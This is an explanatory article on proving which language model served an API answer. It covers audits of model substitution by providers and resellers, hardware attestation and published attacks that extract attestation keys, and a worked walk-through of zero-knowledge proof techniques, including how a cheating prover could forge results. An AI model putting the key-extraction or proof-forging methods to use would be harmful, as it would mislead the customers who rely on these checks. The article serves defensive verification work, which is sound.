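# Proving which AI model ran without trusting the hardware: zero-knowledge proofs and multiparty computation

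## The problem: knowing which model produced an answer

Most people who build on a large language model reach it through an API (application programming interface). Their program sends text to a provider's server, names a model, and gets text back, at a price that depends on the model and the length of the text. The customer cannot see what happens on the server. A provider could pass the request to a smaller model, bill for the large one, and return text that looks much the same. The field of verifiable inference ("inference" means running a trained model on an input) tries to solve this problem by having the provider supply, along with the answer, evidence that a particular model produced it.

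The most obvious motive for substitution is money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a provider that advertises Llama-3.1-405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but runs the 70-billion-weight version. A provider can also quantise the advertised model, rounding its numbers to a small set of integers to save memory. Some substitution is innocent, such as when a busy service sends overflow requests to another version of the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also describes changes made by others, including routing services that swap models to cut costs and attackers who tamper with the text on its way to the user.

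### What audits have found

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, examined 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider's address) that nine companies offered in the summer of 2024 for four Llama models. Llama suited the purpose because Meta publishes the weights, so the auditors could run the genuine model themselves. They put the same 20 to 25 prompts to both, collected ten answers per prompt on average, and measured the distance between the two piles of answers:

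D(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2·E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the reference model to the same prompt, q and q′ are two answers from the API, E is the average over such pairs, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. If the same model wrote both sets of answers, an answer resembles those in the other set as much as those in its own, and D is close to zero. The auditors then compared D with the values that chance alone produces. Eleven of the 31 endpoints differed from both Meta's full-precision weights and the common 16-bit version, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was 0.03 from Meta's weights, about as far as the same Llama model is from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different company's model.

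This does not prove fraud. Quantisation, a hidden watermark or a bug in the code that picks words can each make a provider's answers differ from the original model's, and the test cannot tell these causes apart. Still, only two of the nine companies had disclosed any such change.

Resold access looks worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", resellers who offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in countries the developers do not serve, and who do not document where the requests go. The researchers found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they audited three of the services, testing eight models on each. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends chosen questions and looks for the known model with the closest answers. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed, and another three matched the right model, but their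 answers were suspiciously far from it. On test endpoints the researchers built themselves, where they knew which model was running, the tool missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. One reseller charged 1.09 times the official price for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

Some of these results are hard to interpret. The model sold as "GPT-5" at two resellers matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, yet it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a competition mathematics test, a much smaller drop than expected from so small a model. There is good evidence that those endpoints did not behave like GPT-5, since the test of Gao and colleagues also rejected them, but the evidence that the replacement was GLM-4-9B is much weaker. Gemini-2.5-flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers,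 yet its accuracy on medical examination questions fell from 83.82% to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short. If they are right, a customer can receive the correct weights but not the service advertised.

As far as anyone knows, none of these providers was trying to defeat an audit. Cai and colleagues tested what happens when a provider does try. Text classifiers that tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy did no better than chance at separating a model from its own quantised copy. When the provider sent only a fifth of the requests to the quantised copy, the distance test raised an alarm about as often as it would by chance. A provider who recognises well-known benchmark questions can also answer those with the real model and everything else with a cheaper one. The probabilities a model assigns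 to each word are a stronger signal, but many providers withhold them, and the auditor needs its own copy of the weights for comparison, which rules out closed models. Checking for identical text doesn't work either. Over 100 prompts, with all randomness switched off, the commercial services never exactly reproduced the output of the researchers' local copy, probably because GPUs and serving software differ in small details of their arithmetic.

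Detection has improved since then. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that needs only text. It searches for individual answers that are atypical of the claimed model at every temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. On 26 honest endpoints, its false-alarm rate stayed at or below 6.9%. When a provider substituted 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Mixing in a few answers from a cheaper model is therefore riskier for a provider than it was in 2025. But the test evaluates a stream of traffic. A customer who has to act on one answer still can't determine which model produced it, because partial substitution leaves no visible trace in a single response.

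### The claim to be proved

A check on a single answer needs an exact claim. Write W for the weights, x for the input, and f for the procedure that turns the two into an output. The provider's claim is then

y = f(W, x)

where y is the output that the customer received and W is a set of weights that the provider fixed beforehand. A good deal hangs on what goes into f and x. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so x has to include the random numbers as well as the prompt. The settings belong in the claim too. If it leaves out the reasoning budget, a service like the cut-down Gemini passes, since its weights are the right ones.

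The prover is the party that ran the computation and wants to be believed, and the verifier is the party that checks it. To act as the prover, the provider must first publish a commitment to its weights W, which is a short value that fixes one exact set of data without revealing it. If a provider publishes a 32-byte commitment in January and alters a single weight in March, the altered model no longer matches the commitment. A proof of inference shows that the committed weights, run on a stated input, gave a stated output.

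Cryptographers require such a proof to have three properties. Completeness means that the verifier (the customer's software) accepts an honest proof from the prover (the provider) that it ran the committed model on the customer's question. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability. If the provider ran the 70-billion-parameter model, got a different answer from the one the 405-billion-parameter model would have given, and attached a proof naming the larger model, the chance that the customer's software accepts it might be one in 2^100. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. A competitor who collects a million proofs learns that the committed weights yield those million answers, but learns nothing more about the weights than the answers already reveal.

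These definitions leave two gaps. First, the claim is true whenever W yields y on x, so proving it doesn't show who did the calculation or on what machine. Second, a commitment doesn't identify the model by name. For an open model such as Llama, anyone with the published weights can confirm that the commitment matches them, provided the provider discloses any randomness used to make it. For a closed model, the customer has to take the developer's word that the committed weights are those of the advertised model. The customer can still verify that the same weights produced today's answer and last month's, as well as the answers of everyone else who checks against the same commitment.

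### Attestation and the chip maker's word

Commercial services already offer another kind of evidence called hardware attestation, a statement about what software a chip is running, signed with a key inside the chip. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that a processor keeps separate from the rest of the machine. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), TEEs aim to keep data private and intact even when an attacker can change any of the system's software. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia has a confidential computing mode for its GPUs.

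*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how a customer can check what code a provider is running. The provider publishes the source code of its serving software and a fingerprint of the finished program. The hardware signs a certificate of the code running in the protected machine. The customer's program checks the signature, compares the fingerprint in the certificate with the published one, and only then sends its encrypted prompt. The fingerprints must cover the weights as well as the code for the certificate to help identify the model. These protections slow the model only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 and found that the TEE reduced throughput by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% with a single request. In the spring of 2025 they judged TEEs the most robust defence against substitution.

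The checker in this arrangement trusts the maker's keys and trusts that nobody has extracted one from a chip. In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on the second assumption. All three require physical access to the server, because they use a small device placed on the connection between processor and memory. Researchers at KU Leuven, the University of Birmingham and elsewhere developed Battering RAM. KU Leuven put the cost of the device at under 50 euros and reported that it could extract sensitive information from servers with SGX or SEV protection. A team at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap, which obtained SGX's attestation key with less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Both attacks worked only on the older DDR4 memory. The WireTap researchers then extended their method to DDR5 under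 the name TEE.fail, which allowed them to attack TDX and SEV-SNP. According to the researchers' website, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025), some of the attestation keys came from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. Nvidia's GPU mode relies on these same processors for its trust, and SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the attack also breaks GPU attestation.

Anyone who holds an attestation key can sign a certificate for software that never ran. This is a particular problem for detecting model substitution, because the party with a motive to cheat often has the server in its own building and has time to open it and try to extract the key.

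The vendors did not dispute the findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), a reply to the Battering RAM team, gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue a mitigation for TEE.fail. Excluding physical attacks is defensible when the customer trusts the cloud operator to guard the building and worries mainly about malicious software, but it does little for a customer who doubts the operator.

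Attestation can also fail when the chip is intact. Miller recounts two break-ins from November 2026. At Phala, a company that sells only TEE-based inference, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker went through a faulty proxy to reach an administrative function in the model-serving program that had no password, then ran malicious code. An attestation identifies the code but doesn't show whether it has vulnerabilities, and Miller knew of only one professional audit of the software underneath these services. The approach is still spreading, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference of this kind.

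### Trusting something other than a chip

Zero-knowledge proofs replace trust in the chip maker with trust in a mathematical assumption. The prover computes the answer and then a proof that the arithmetic behind it is correct, and the verifier checks that proof on its own computer. To cheat, the prover would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible, such as finding two different sets of data with the same hash (a short fingerprint that a fixed public formula computes from any data). The verifier also has to assume that the proof system's design and code contain no mistake that lets false proofs through. Producing a proof takes a lot of computation. In 2024 Gao and colleagues set proofs aside as far too slow for language models, citing a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction of a small image classifier. By November 2026 Anthropic had released a prototype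 called FlashProve. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it proves the answers of a 400-billion-parameter model.

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) relies instead on enough of the participating organisations refusing to collude. Together they compute a result without seeing one another's inputs. For example, a developer could split its weights into random-looking pieces, and the customer could do the same with the question. Two separately owned servers could then compute the answer from the pieces without either being able to read the weights or the question. Researchers developed MPC for privacy, which does not by itself prove which model ran. For that, the protocol must also catch a server that departs from its instructions, and someone must establish that the pieces belong to the right weights, which again requires the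 commitment. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of MPC's overhead to the messages the parties must exchange.

Both methods are "hardware-free" only in the sense that the guarantee of a correct answer does not depend on a special chip. The work still runs on ordinary GPUs and CPUs, and proofs take a lot of computation. If the provider's GPU is faulty or rigged, the proof it produces fails the check, whereas a TEE whose key has leaked can produce a false certificate that passes. The customer still has to trust the machine that runs the check. Secrecy also depends on hardware, because the prover's machines hold the weights in readable form while they make a proof, and an intruder who breaks into both servers of a two-server system can reconstruct the data split between them. A proof of inference also does not show which chips did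 the work, where they are, or what else they were computing at the time.

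## How a proof works: one layer of a small network, step by step

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Each layer takes a table of numbers that represents the text so far, multiplies it by tables of weights, and applies a few functions that are not sums or products. A customer could check a layer by repeating it, but that would require the secret weights and about as much computing as the provider used. Proof systems avoid the repetition by turning the tables into polynomials and comparing the polynomials at random points. Many of the systems for neural networks use two protocols called sumcheck and GKR. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains that both protocols suit computations arranged in layers.

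The method can be followed by hand on a very small layer. Let A hold the inputs and B the weights:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]  B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

The prover claims that their product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. All arithmetic is modulo 97, which means only the remainder after division by 97 counts, so 100 becomes 3 and −3 becomes 94. Whole numbers modulo a prime form a finite field, where addition, multiplication and division work without rounding. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which becomes 1.

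### From matrices to polynomials

Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. The polynomial a(i, k) = 1 + 2i + k then gives the entry of A in row i and column k: a(0, 0) is 1, a(1, 1) is 4, and so on. The other two matrices become

b(k, j) = 5 + 2k + j
c(i, j) = 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij

The textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) proves that every such table has exactly one matching polynomial with degree at most one in each variable. This polynomial is called the table's multilinear extension. It has one variable for each binary digit of an entry's position, so a table with a million entries needs 20 variables.

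The rule for multiplying matrices says that

c(i, j) = a(i, 0)·b(0, j) + a(i, 1)·b(1, j)

This equation holds when i and j are each 0 or 1. Both sides have degree at most one in i and in j, so if they agree on those four points they agree everywhere, including at rows and columns the matrices do not have. After the prover has fixed C, the verifier draws the random point (2, 3). The left side is 19 + 48 + 9 + 24 = 100. On the right side, a(2, k) = 5 + k and b(k, 3) = 8 + 2k, so summing their products over k = 0 and k = 1 gives 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100. Both sides are 3 modulo 97.

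Now suppose the prover changes the 50 in C to 51. The polynomial for C becomes 19 + 24i + 3j + 5ij, and its value at (2, 3) is 106, or 9 modulo 97, instead of 3. The false polynomial differs from the true one by ij, which is zero only if i or j is zero. That happens at 193 of the 9,409 possible points, so a check at a random point misses the change about 2% of the time. Checking one random entry of C would miss it 75% of the time. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, any two different polynomials of total degree d agree on at most a fraction d/|F| of all points, where |F| is the number of elements in the field, so the bound here is 2/97.

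### The sumcheck

If the verifier has C, it can work out the left side alone. The right side would require all the weights and, in a real layer, a sum of thousands of terms. The sumcheck protocol leaves that work to the prover. It replaces the index k with a variable x:

g(x) = (5 + x)(8 + 2x) = 40 + 18x + 2x²

The prover sends the three coefficients, and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, which matches c(2, 3). The verifier then draws x = 4 and computes g(4) = 144, which is 47 modulo 97. If g is genuine, a(2, 4) × b(4, 3) must also equal 47 modulo 97. The prover states that the two factors are 9 and 16, and the verifier confirms that their product is 144. The claim about a sum over the whole inner dimension has now been reduced to two claims about single points, a(2, 4) = 9 and b(4, 3) = 16.

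A prover who changed 50 to 51 cannot pass the first check with the genuine g, because the verifier now expects g(0) + g(1) to be 9 and the genuine g gives 3. The prover can send a false polynomial instead. If it knew in advance that the verifier would draw 4, it could send 85 + 31x + 2x², which gives 9 in the first check and matches the genuine g's value of 47 at x = 4. At every other x, this forgery gives a wrong value, leaving the prover to defend a false claim about a or b. Any forgery can agree with g at no more than two points, because the difference between two different quadratics has at most two zeros. The forgery therefore goes undetected with probability at most 2/97. Adding the 2/97 chance that the point (i, j) did not reveal the error in C, the whole check misses a false C at most about 4% of the time.

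A sum of 2ⁿ terms has n variables, and the prover and verifier handle one variable per round, so an inner dimension of 5,120 takes 13 rounds. Worldcoin's developer document *Matrix Multiplication Layer* also describes one quadratic per round. The chance of error is at most n·d/|F|, where d is the highest degree in any one variable.

An error of 4% is too high for practical use, but a larger field reduces it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover that runs on a single GPU and handles open models such as Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba. The prover uses a field of about 2³¹ elements, chosen because each element fits in a machine word. Some of its polynomials have degrees up to 19, so if the random points came from the same field, a cheat would succeed about once in 110 million attempts, and a GPU can make that many attempts quickly. Sable therefore draws its random points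 from an extension field of about 2¹²⁴ elements, each made of four elements of the original field. This reduces the chance that a cheat passes a round to about 2⁻¹²⁰.

### From layer to layer

Two claims remain. In a network with several layers, A is the output of an earlier layer, so the prover and verifier can treat a(2, 4) = 9 the way they treated c(2, 3) = 3. They run another sumcheck on the earlier layer, which leaves a claim about that layer's input, and continue backwards until they reach the network's input. This is the GKR protocol, which Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced in 2008. ChainSafe's *Understanding GKR* describes it as applying sumcheck repeatedly, starting from the claim about the output. If A is the customer's own prompt, the verifier computes a(2, 4) = 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 directly.

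Transformers, the networks behind language models, complicate this a little because they add each layer's input back to its output. This produces two claims about the same table, at two different points. The prover combines them with random coefficients and runs one more sumcheck, which leaves a single claim at a new point.

The verifier never reads a layer's internal tables. But each layer leaves a claim about its weights, such as b(4, 3) = 16, which the verifier cannot check directly because it does not have B.

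### Opening the commitment to the weights

The provider fixed B in advance with a polynomial commitment, which lets the provider show the value of the committed polynomial at any one point without handing over B. An ordinary hash would not be enough, because the verifier would need all of B to check it.

Hash-based schemes do this by folding. Start with the rows of B, [5, 6] and [7, 8], and combine them with the first coordinate, 4:

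(1 − 4)·[5, 6] + 4·[7, 8] = [13, 14]

Combining the two results with the second coordinate, 3, gives (1 − 3)·13 + 3·14 = 16. Each fold halves the table, and the last number left is the value at the chosen point. To make the folding checkable, the prover first encodes the table with a Reed–Solomon code. It treats the entries as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates that polynomial at twice as many positions as there are entries. The encodings of two different tables differ in more than half of their positions, and altering even a single weight changes the values at almost all of them. The prover hashes the encoded table into a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top hash fixes everything below it, and does the same for the folded versions. The verifier asks for the values at a few random positions and checks that each folded value follows from the ones before it.

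Sable uses a version called BaseFold, which runs another sumcheck to move the claim to a new random point and uses the random numbers drawn during that sumcheck for the folds. The verifier queries 153 positions. If the table is not what the prover claims, it passes each query with probability at most about 0.72, and all 153 with probability about 2⁻⁷³. Before learning the positions, the prover must also solve a hashing puzzle that takes about 2³⁰ tries, which adds that much computation to each attempt at cheating.

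Curve-based schemes replace the hash tree with points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number (the discrete logarithm) is believed to be infeasible. KZG, the best-known scheme, represents the whole table as one 48-byte curve point. Opening a table of 2³⁵ weights takes 35 such points, less than 2 kilobytes. Hash-based openings are far bigger. Sable's proof for a 4,096-token text is 134.8 MiB, much of it from the 153 queries, which each open about 32,600 columns of data.

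KZG commitments are small, but they require a trusted setup. Someone must generate public parameters from a secret random number and then destroy the secret, because anyone who keeps it can open a commitment to false values. Setup ceremonies usually spread the secret over many participants, so that only one of them has to be honest. Some curve-based schemes don't need a trusted setup. Thaler lists Dory as transparent, meaning that its parameters involve no secret. But a large quantum computer could break all curve-based schemes, because it could compute discrete logarithms. Hash-based schemes need no secret, and no known quantum attack breaks a good hash function, though the best known attacks make somewhat longer hashes necessary.

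*Sumcheck, MLEs and GKR* points out that a prover can combine the two by verifying a large proof inside Groth16, a curve-based system with very short proofs, and sending only the short proof. The customer then downloads very little but again relies on the curve and its setup.

### Turning real numbers into field elements

The example used whole numbers, but language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. The order of operations can therefore change the result. In 32-bit floating point, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. GPU software changes the order of its sums depending on how many requests it is serving. Solberg notes that one changed word choice changes every later word too, so the proof needs a function that gives exactly one answer.

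Quantisation turns each weight into a whole number by multiplying it by a chosen scale and rounding. With a scale of 32, the weight 0.37 becomes 12 and −1.2 becomes −38. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs about training, does the same and then reduces the results modulo the prime, so in the small field −38 would be stored as 59. Sable rounds its weights to whole numbers between −127 and 127, with a separate power-of-two scale for each output column.

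Multiplying two scaled numbers multiplies their scales, so the model must keep dividing to bring its values back into range. Division with rounding isn't a polynomial operation. The usual trick is for the prover to supply the quotient and show that the remainder is small. To divide 50 by 8 and round to the nearest whole number, it supplies c = 6 and shows that

50 + 4 − 8c

lies between 0 and 7. It does, since the result is 6. With c = 7 the result would be −2, which is 95 in the field, and the check fails.

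The check also accepts the false quotient c = 31, because the result is then −194, which is −2 × 97 and therefore 0 in the field. For the same reason, a prover could replace the 50 in C with 147 and no check in the field would detect the change. Every number therefore needs a proof that it is small enough not to wrap around the prime. For the quotient, a second check that c lies between 0 and 7 is enough. Wrapping is a real danger in a small field, because a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹ and Sable's prime is just under 2³¹. Solberg gives size limits for every equation in the system. During development, when one of these limits was missing, a randomised search found false values that the checks could have accepted.

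Those limits also assume that the committed weights lie between −127 and 127. Anyone can check this for an open model, but a closed model would need a separate proof of the weights' range. That proof would only have to be made once per model, but Solberg has not built it.

Rounding also changes the model. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher. The effect on standard tests is smaller. The integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a set of school mathematics problems.

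Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that providers don't actually run the integer model. If a provider serves answers from its ordinary floating-point engine and tries to prove them with the integer model, the two will sometimes disagree, and an honest provider will then be unable to produce a proof. This is a fair objection to proving answers after the fact, but it doesn't apply if the provider serves the integer model itself, as Solberg intends. In that case, customers have to accept the change in quality and the provider has to give up its usual software. Song instead proposes checking samples of the floating-point work to within a rounding tolerance, which proves a weaker statement.

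### Lookup arguments

The remaining operations are harder to prove than division. ReLU, a common activation function, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In a finite field, "negative" is only a convention (95 stands for −2), so there is no simple formula for ReLU. A polynomial that matched ReLU on all 16-bit inputs would be zero on more than 32,000 of them but not on all of them, so its degree would have to be above 32,000. Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions that add up to one, uses exponentials and a division, and normalisation uses a square root.

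A lookup argument avoids the formula. The prover and verifier agree on a table of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is somewhere in the table. For ReLU on the numbers from −2 to 2 the table is

(−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2)

Suppose a layer applied ReLU three times and used the pairs (1, 1), (−2, 0) and (1, 1). The prover commits to these pairs and to how often each row of the table occurs, which is once for (−2, 0), twice for (1, 1) and never for the rest. Only then does the verifier draw two random numbers. It uses the first, say 10, to squeeze each pair into one number, input + 10 × output. The pairs used become 11, 95 and 11, and the table becomes 95, 96, 0, 11 and 22. The second random number, Z, goes into the identity

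Σ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σ m(v)/(Z − v)

where the left side runs over the values aᵢ that the prover used, the right side over the table's rows v, and m(v) is the number of times row v occurs. With Z = 20 the left side is 1/9 + 1/22 + 1/9. In the field 1/9 is 54 and 1/22 is 75, so the sum is 183, or 86. The right side is 2 × 54 + 1 × 75, also 86.

If the prover had claimed that ReLU(−2) is 2, that pair would have become 18. The left side would then be 54 + 49 + 54 = 157, which is 60 modulo 97, while the right side stayed at 86. No choice of counts makes the two sides equal for more than a few values of Z, because the left side has a term 1/(Z − 18) and the table has no row with the value 18. The formula is called a logarithmic derivative because differentiating the logarithm of the product of all the terms (Z − aᵢ) gives the left side. Ulrich Haböck proposed this method, LogUp, in 2022.

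The lookup check also has a wrap-around problem. A prover who used the false pair 97 times would add 97/(Z − 18) to the left side, which is zero modulo 97, so the check would not detect the false pair. The number of lookups in one check must therefore stay below the prime. A 16,384-token proof in Sable makes about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups, more than 300 times Sable's prime, so the prover has to split them into 726 batches, each with its own counts.

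Proving a sum of fractions requires no new tools, because n₀/q₀ and n₁/q₁ add up to (n₀q₁ + n₁q₀)/(q₀q₁), which involves only sums and products. The prover adds the fractions in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, until one fraction remains. These additions form a tree, which GKR checks one level at a time.

Sable uses one table of 2²⁶ rows, about 67 million, for all of its fixed functions and for checking that numbers are in range. For softmax, the prover first names the largest attention score in each row and proves that it is one of the scores. The prover then subtracts every score from that maximum and looks up the exponential of each difference. The table has no rows for negative differences, so the lookup fails if the prover names too small a maximum. The results are whole numbers from 0 to 1,024, and a second lookup gives the reciprocal needed to divide them by their sum. Normalisation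 similarly uses one lookup for a reciprocal square root. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also builds attention, normalisation and the encoding of word positions out of sumchecks and lookups.

### Removing the conversation

So far the verifier has drawn its random numbers in a live exchange with the prover. Real proofs replace this exchange with the Fiat–Shamir transform. The prover hashes the commitment, the prompt, the claimed output and every message it has produced so far, and uses the hash as the next random number. The verifier recomputes the same hashes when it checks the proof. The proof is then a single file that anyone can check later.

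This only works if the hash covers everything that should have been fixed beforehand. If it left out C, the prover would learn the point (2, 3) first and could then look for a false C that fits it. One example is [[16, 22], [43, 51]], which has two wrong entries but whose polynomial still gives 100 at (2, 3).

A prover working alone can also secretly change some harmless detail and retry until the hash produces a number that lets a false claim pass. With the 4% error of the small example, a few dozen attempts would probably be enough. In Sable, the chance of success after Q hash computations is at most about Q × 2⁻¹⁰³, so even 2⁸⁰ computations, an enormous amount of work, would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of success. This calculation treats the hash as a perfectly random function, and researchers have found attacks on proof systems and implementations where that assumption failed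 or the list of hashed data was wrong.

### Hiding the weights

Nothing so far is zero knowledge. The statement b(4, 3) = 16 is a linear equation in the four weights:

6·5 − 9·6 − 8·7 + 12·8 = 16

Four proofs at four suitable points would give four equations, which anyone could solve for B. Sable similarly leaks information through the positions its verifier opens. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal every weight, so recommends the system only for open models.

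The standard remedy is to add random noise that the verifier can later subtract. Before the sumcheck, the prover commits to a random polynomial of the same degree as g, for example s(x) = 12 + 50x + 7x², and states that s(0) + s(1) = 81. The verifier draws a random multiplier, 5, and the two run the sumcheck on g + 5s instead of g. The prover sends 3 + 74x + 37x². Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 20 modulo 97, which matches the expected total, 3 + 5 × 81 = 408. At x = 4 the masked polynomial gives 18. The prover opens s(4) = 33, and the verifier subtracts 5 × 33 to recover g(4) = 47. Many different polynomials g are consistent with what the verifier has seen, so it learns nothing about g beyond the sum g(0) + g(1) = 3 and the value g(4) = 47.

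The prover must also hide the factors 9 and 16. It can send commitments to them and prove that the committed numbers multiply to 47. The commitment to the weights also needs random padding, so that the opened positions look random. These steps add work, but much less than the proof itself requires.

### Where the time and memory go

The matrix multiplications are the easy part to prove. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, but to prove the result, the prover only has to fold each matrix down at the random point, which takes a few operations for each of its 17 million entries, and then run a short sumcheck. ChainSafe cites a 2013 result by Thaler in which a prover for matrix multiplication took less than ten times as long as a program that just did the multiplication.

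Most of the prover's work comes from steps other than the multiplications. It has to do a range check or two for each rounded number and a lookup for each activation and attention score, and commit to the values involved. For a 4,096-token text and Qwen2.5-32B, Sable commits to 117 billion numbers, of which only 34 billion are weights, and makes 108 billion lookups, about 26 million per token. Many of the operations are also done in the extension field, where one multiplication takes as much work as 16 ordinary ones.

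In Solberg's profile of the main proving phase, one layer took about 0.9 seconds at 4,096 tokens. Of that, preparing data took 268 milliseconds, the constraints and lookups of the feed-forward part (the stage after attention) took 133, those of softmax took 119, and merging claims before opening the commitments took 100. Softmax takes a larger share of the time on longer texts, because every token has a score for each token before it. At 16,384 tokens, it took 1.25 seconds per layer, out of a little over 4.

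The protocol needs a lot of memory because its random points depend on a hash of all the commitments, so the prover must work through the entire model once before the first sumcheck can begin, and then needs the same intermediate values again. For 16,384 tokens, these values take up several terabytes. Sable stores only the values that pass from one layer to the next and recomputes the rest. It computes each layer's values three times, once to commit to them, once to prove the constraints, and once to answer the verifier's queries. This reduces peak memory use to 72 GiB on the GPU and 174 GiB on the host computer.

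The choice of commitment also affects speed. Curve-based schemes make the prover work in the curve's own field, whose elements are about 255 bits long. Values don't wrap around in a field that large, and random points can come directly from it, but every multiplication takes many machine instructions. Sable's 31-bit numbers are much faster to multiply but require all the extra range checks. Its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model on the same GPU, and about 90 times as long as running the model in 8-bit floating point on a fast commercial-style engine.

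## zkLLM, zkGPT and DeepProve: the first proofs of language-model inference

Sable proves a 4,096-token text from a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds. When Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, ran ZKML, a general-purpose proving tool from 2024, on the much smaller GPT-2, one proof took 67 minutes on a CPU server. GPT-2 is an OpenAI model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million weights. Most of the progress since ZKML came from finding ways to prove the steps that are not sums and products with less computation, and from changing what is proved.

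### zkLLM: looking up attention digit by digit

*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) gave the first proofs of inference for models with up to 13 billion weights. It proves matrix multiplications with sumcheck and the other operations with tlookup, a lookup argument designed to run in parallel on a GPU. The hardest of these other operations was the softmax in attention, because it needs an exponential for every pair of tokens, and a table of exponentials for high-precision scores would be enormous.

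zkLLM's method, zkAttn, splits each attention score into digits. To find e^(−3.47), the prover looks up e^(−3), e^(−0.4) and e^(−0.07) in three tables of ten rows each and multiplies the results. A single table would need 1,000 rows. With 8-bit digits, three tables of 256 rows replace one of almost 17 million.

Softmax also divides each exponential by the sum of them all. zkAttn avoids this division by subtracting the same number from every score, chosen so that the exponentials add up to one. This leaves their proportions unchanged. For the scores 1 and 2, the prover subtracts 2.313 from both, and the exponentials become 0.269 and 0.731. The prover doesn't have to prove how it found 2.313, because no other shift gives a sum of one. Rounding makes the sum only approximately one, so the check has to allow a small tolerance. Solberg notes that zkLLM approximates such functions without specifying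 exactly which integers the served model should produce.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one pass of Meta's Llama-2-13B over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 GPU. The proof was smaller than 200 kB. The provider also has to commit to the weights once, which took another 986 seconds.

### zkGPT: fewer roundings to check

Qu and colleagues wanted proofs that did not need a GPU. They found that the bottleneck was the range checks that every rounding requires. Some operations need only one check if the prover supplies the answer. To prove that 5 is the square root of 30, rounded to a whole number, it shows that

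(2·5 − 1)² ≤ 4·30 < (2·5 + 1)²

or 81 ≤ 120 < 121. If the prover had supplied 6, the first inequality would have been 121 ≤ 120, which is false.

Constraint fusion then removes some of the roundings. Suppose a layer divides 23 by 4 and rounds to 6, then divides by 4 again and rounds to 2. Each rounding needs a range check. Dividing 23 by 16 and rounding once gives 1, which needs only one check and is closer to the exact value of about 1.44. In normalisation, for example, the system no longer rounds the mean and the variance before taking the square root, so one check replaces three. Fusion doesn't work across an exponential, because the exponential uses a lookup table, whose input has to be a whole number.

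The other main change, circuit squeeze, puts the checks for different layers side by side in a wide, shallow circuit. GKR normally goes through a network one layer at a time, and each of GPT-2's layers is too small to keep many processor threads busy. The checks can run in parallel because the prover has already run the model and committed to every rounded value. With 32 threads, the two changes together reduced the proving time for GPT-2 from 52.3 to 21.8 seconds. The proof was 101 KB and took 0.35 seconds to verify.

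On the same model, zkLLM took 15.8 seconds on an A100 GPU. Qu and colleagues argue that zkGPT is nevertheless more efficient, because the A100 has 30 times the computing power of their 16-core CPU. This comparison overstates zkGPT's relative efficiency, because their GPU figure of 312 trillion operations per second is for tensor cores, which multiply matrices of low-precision numbers. Xia and colleagues point out that provers did not use tensor cores until very recently.

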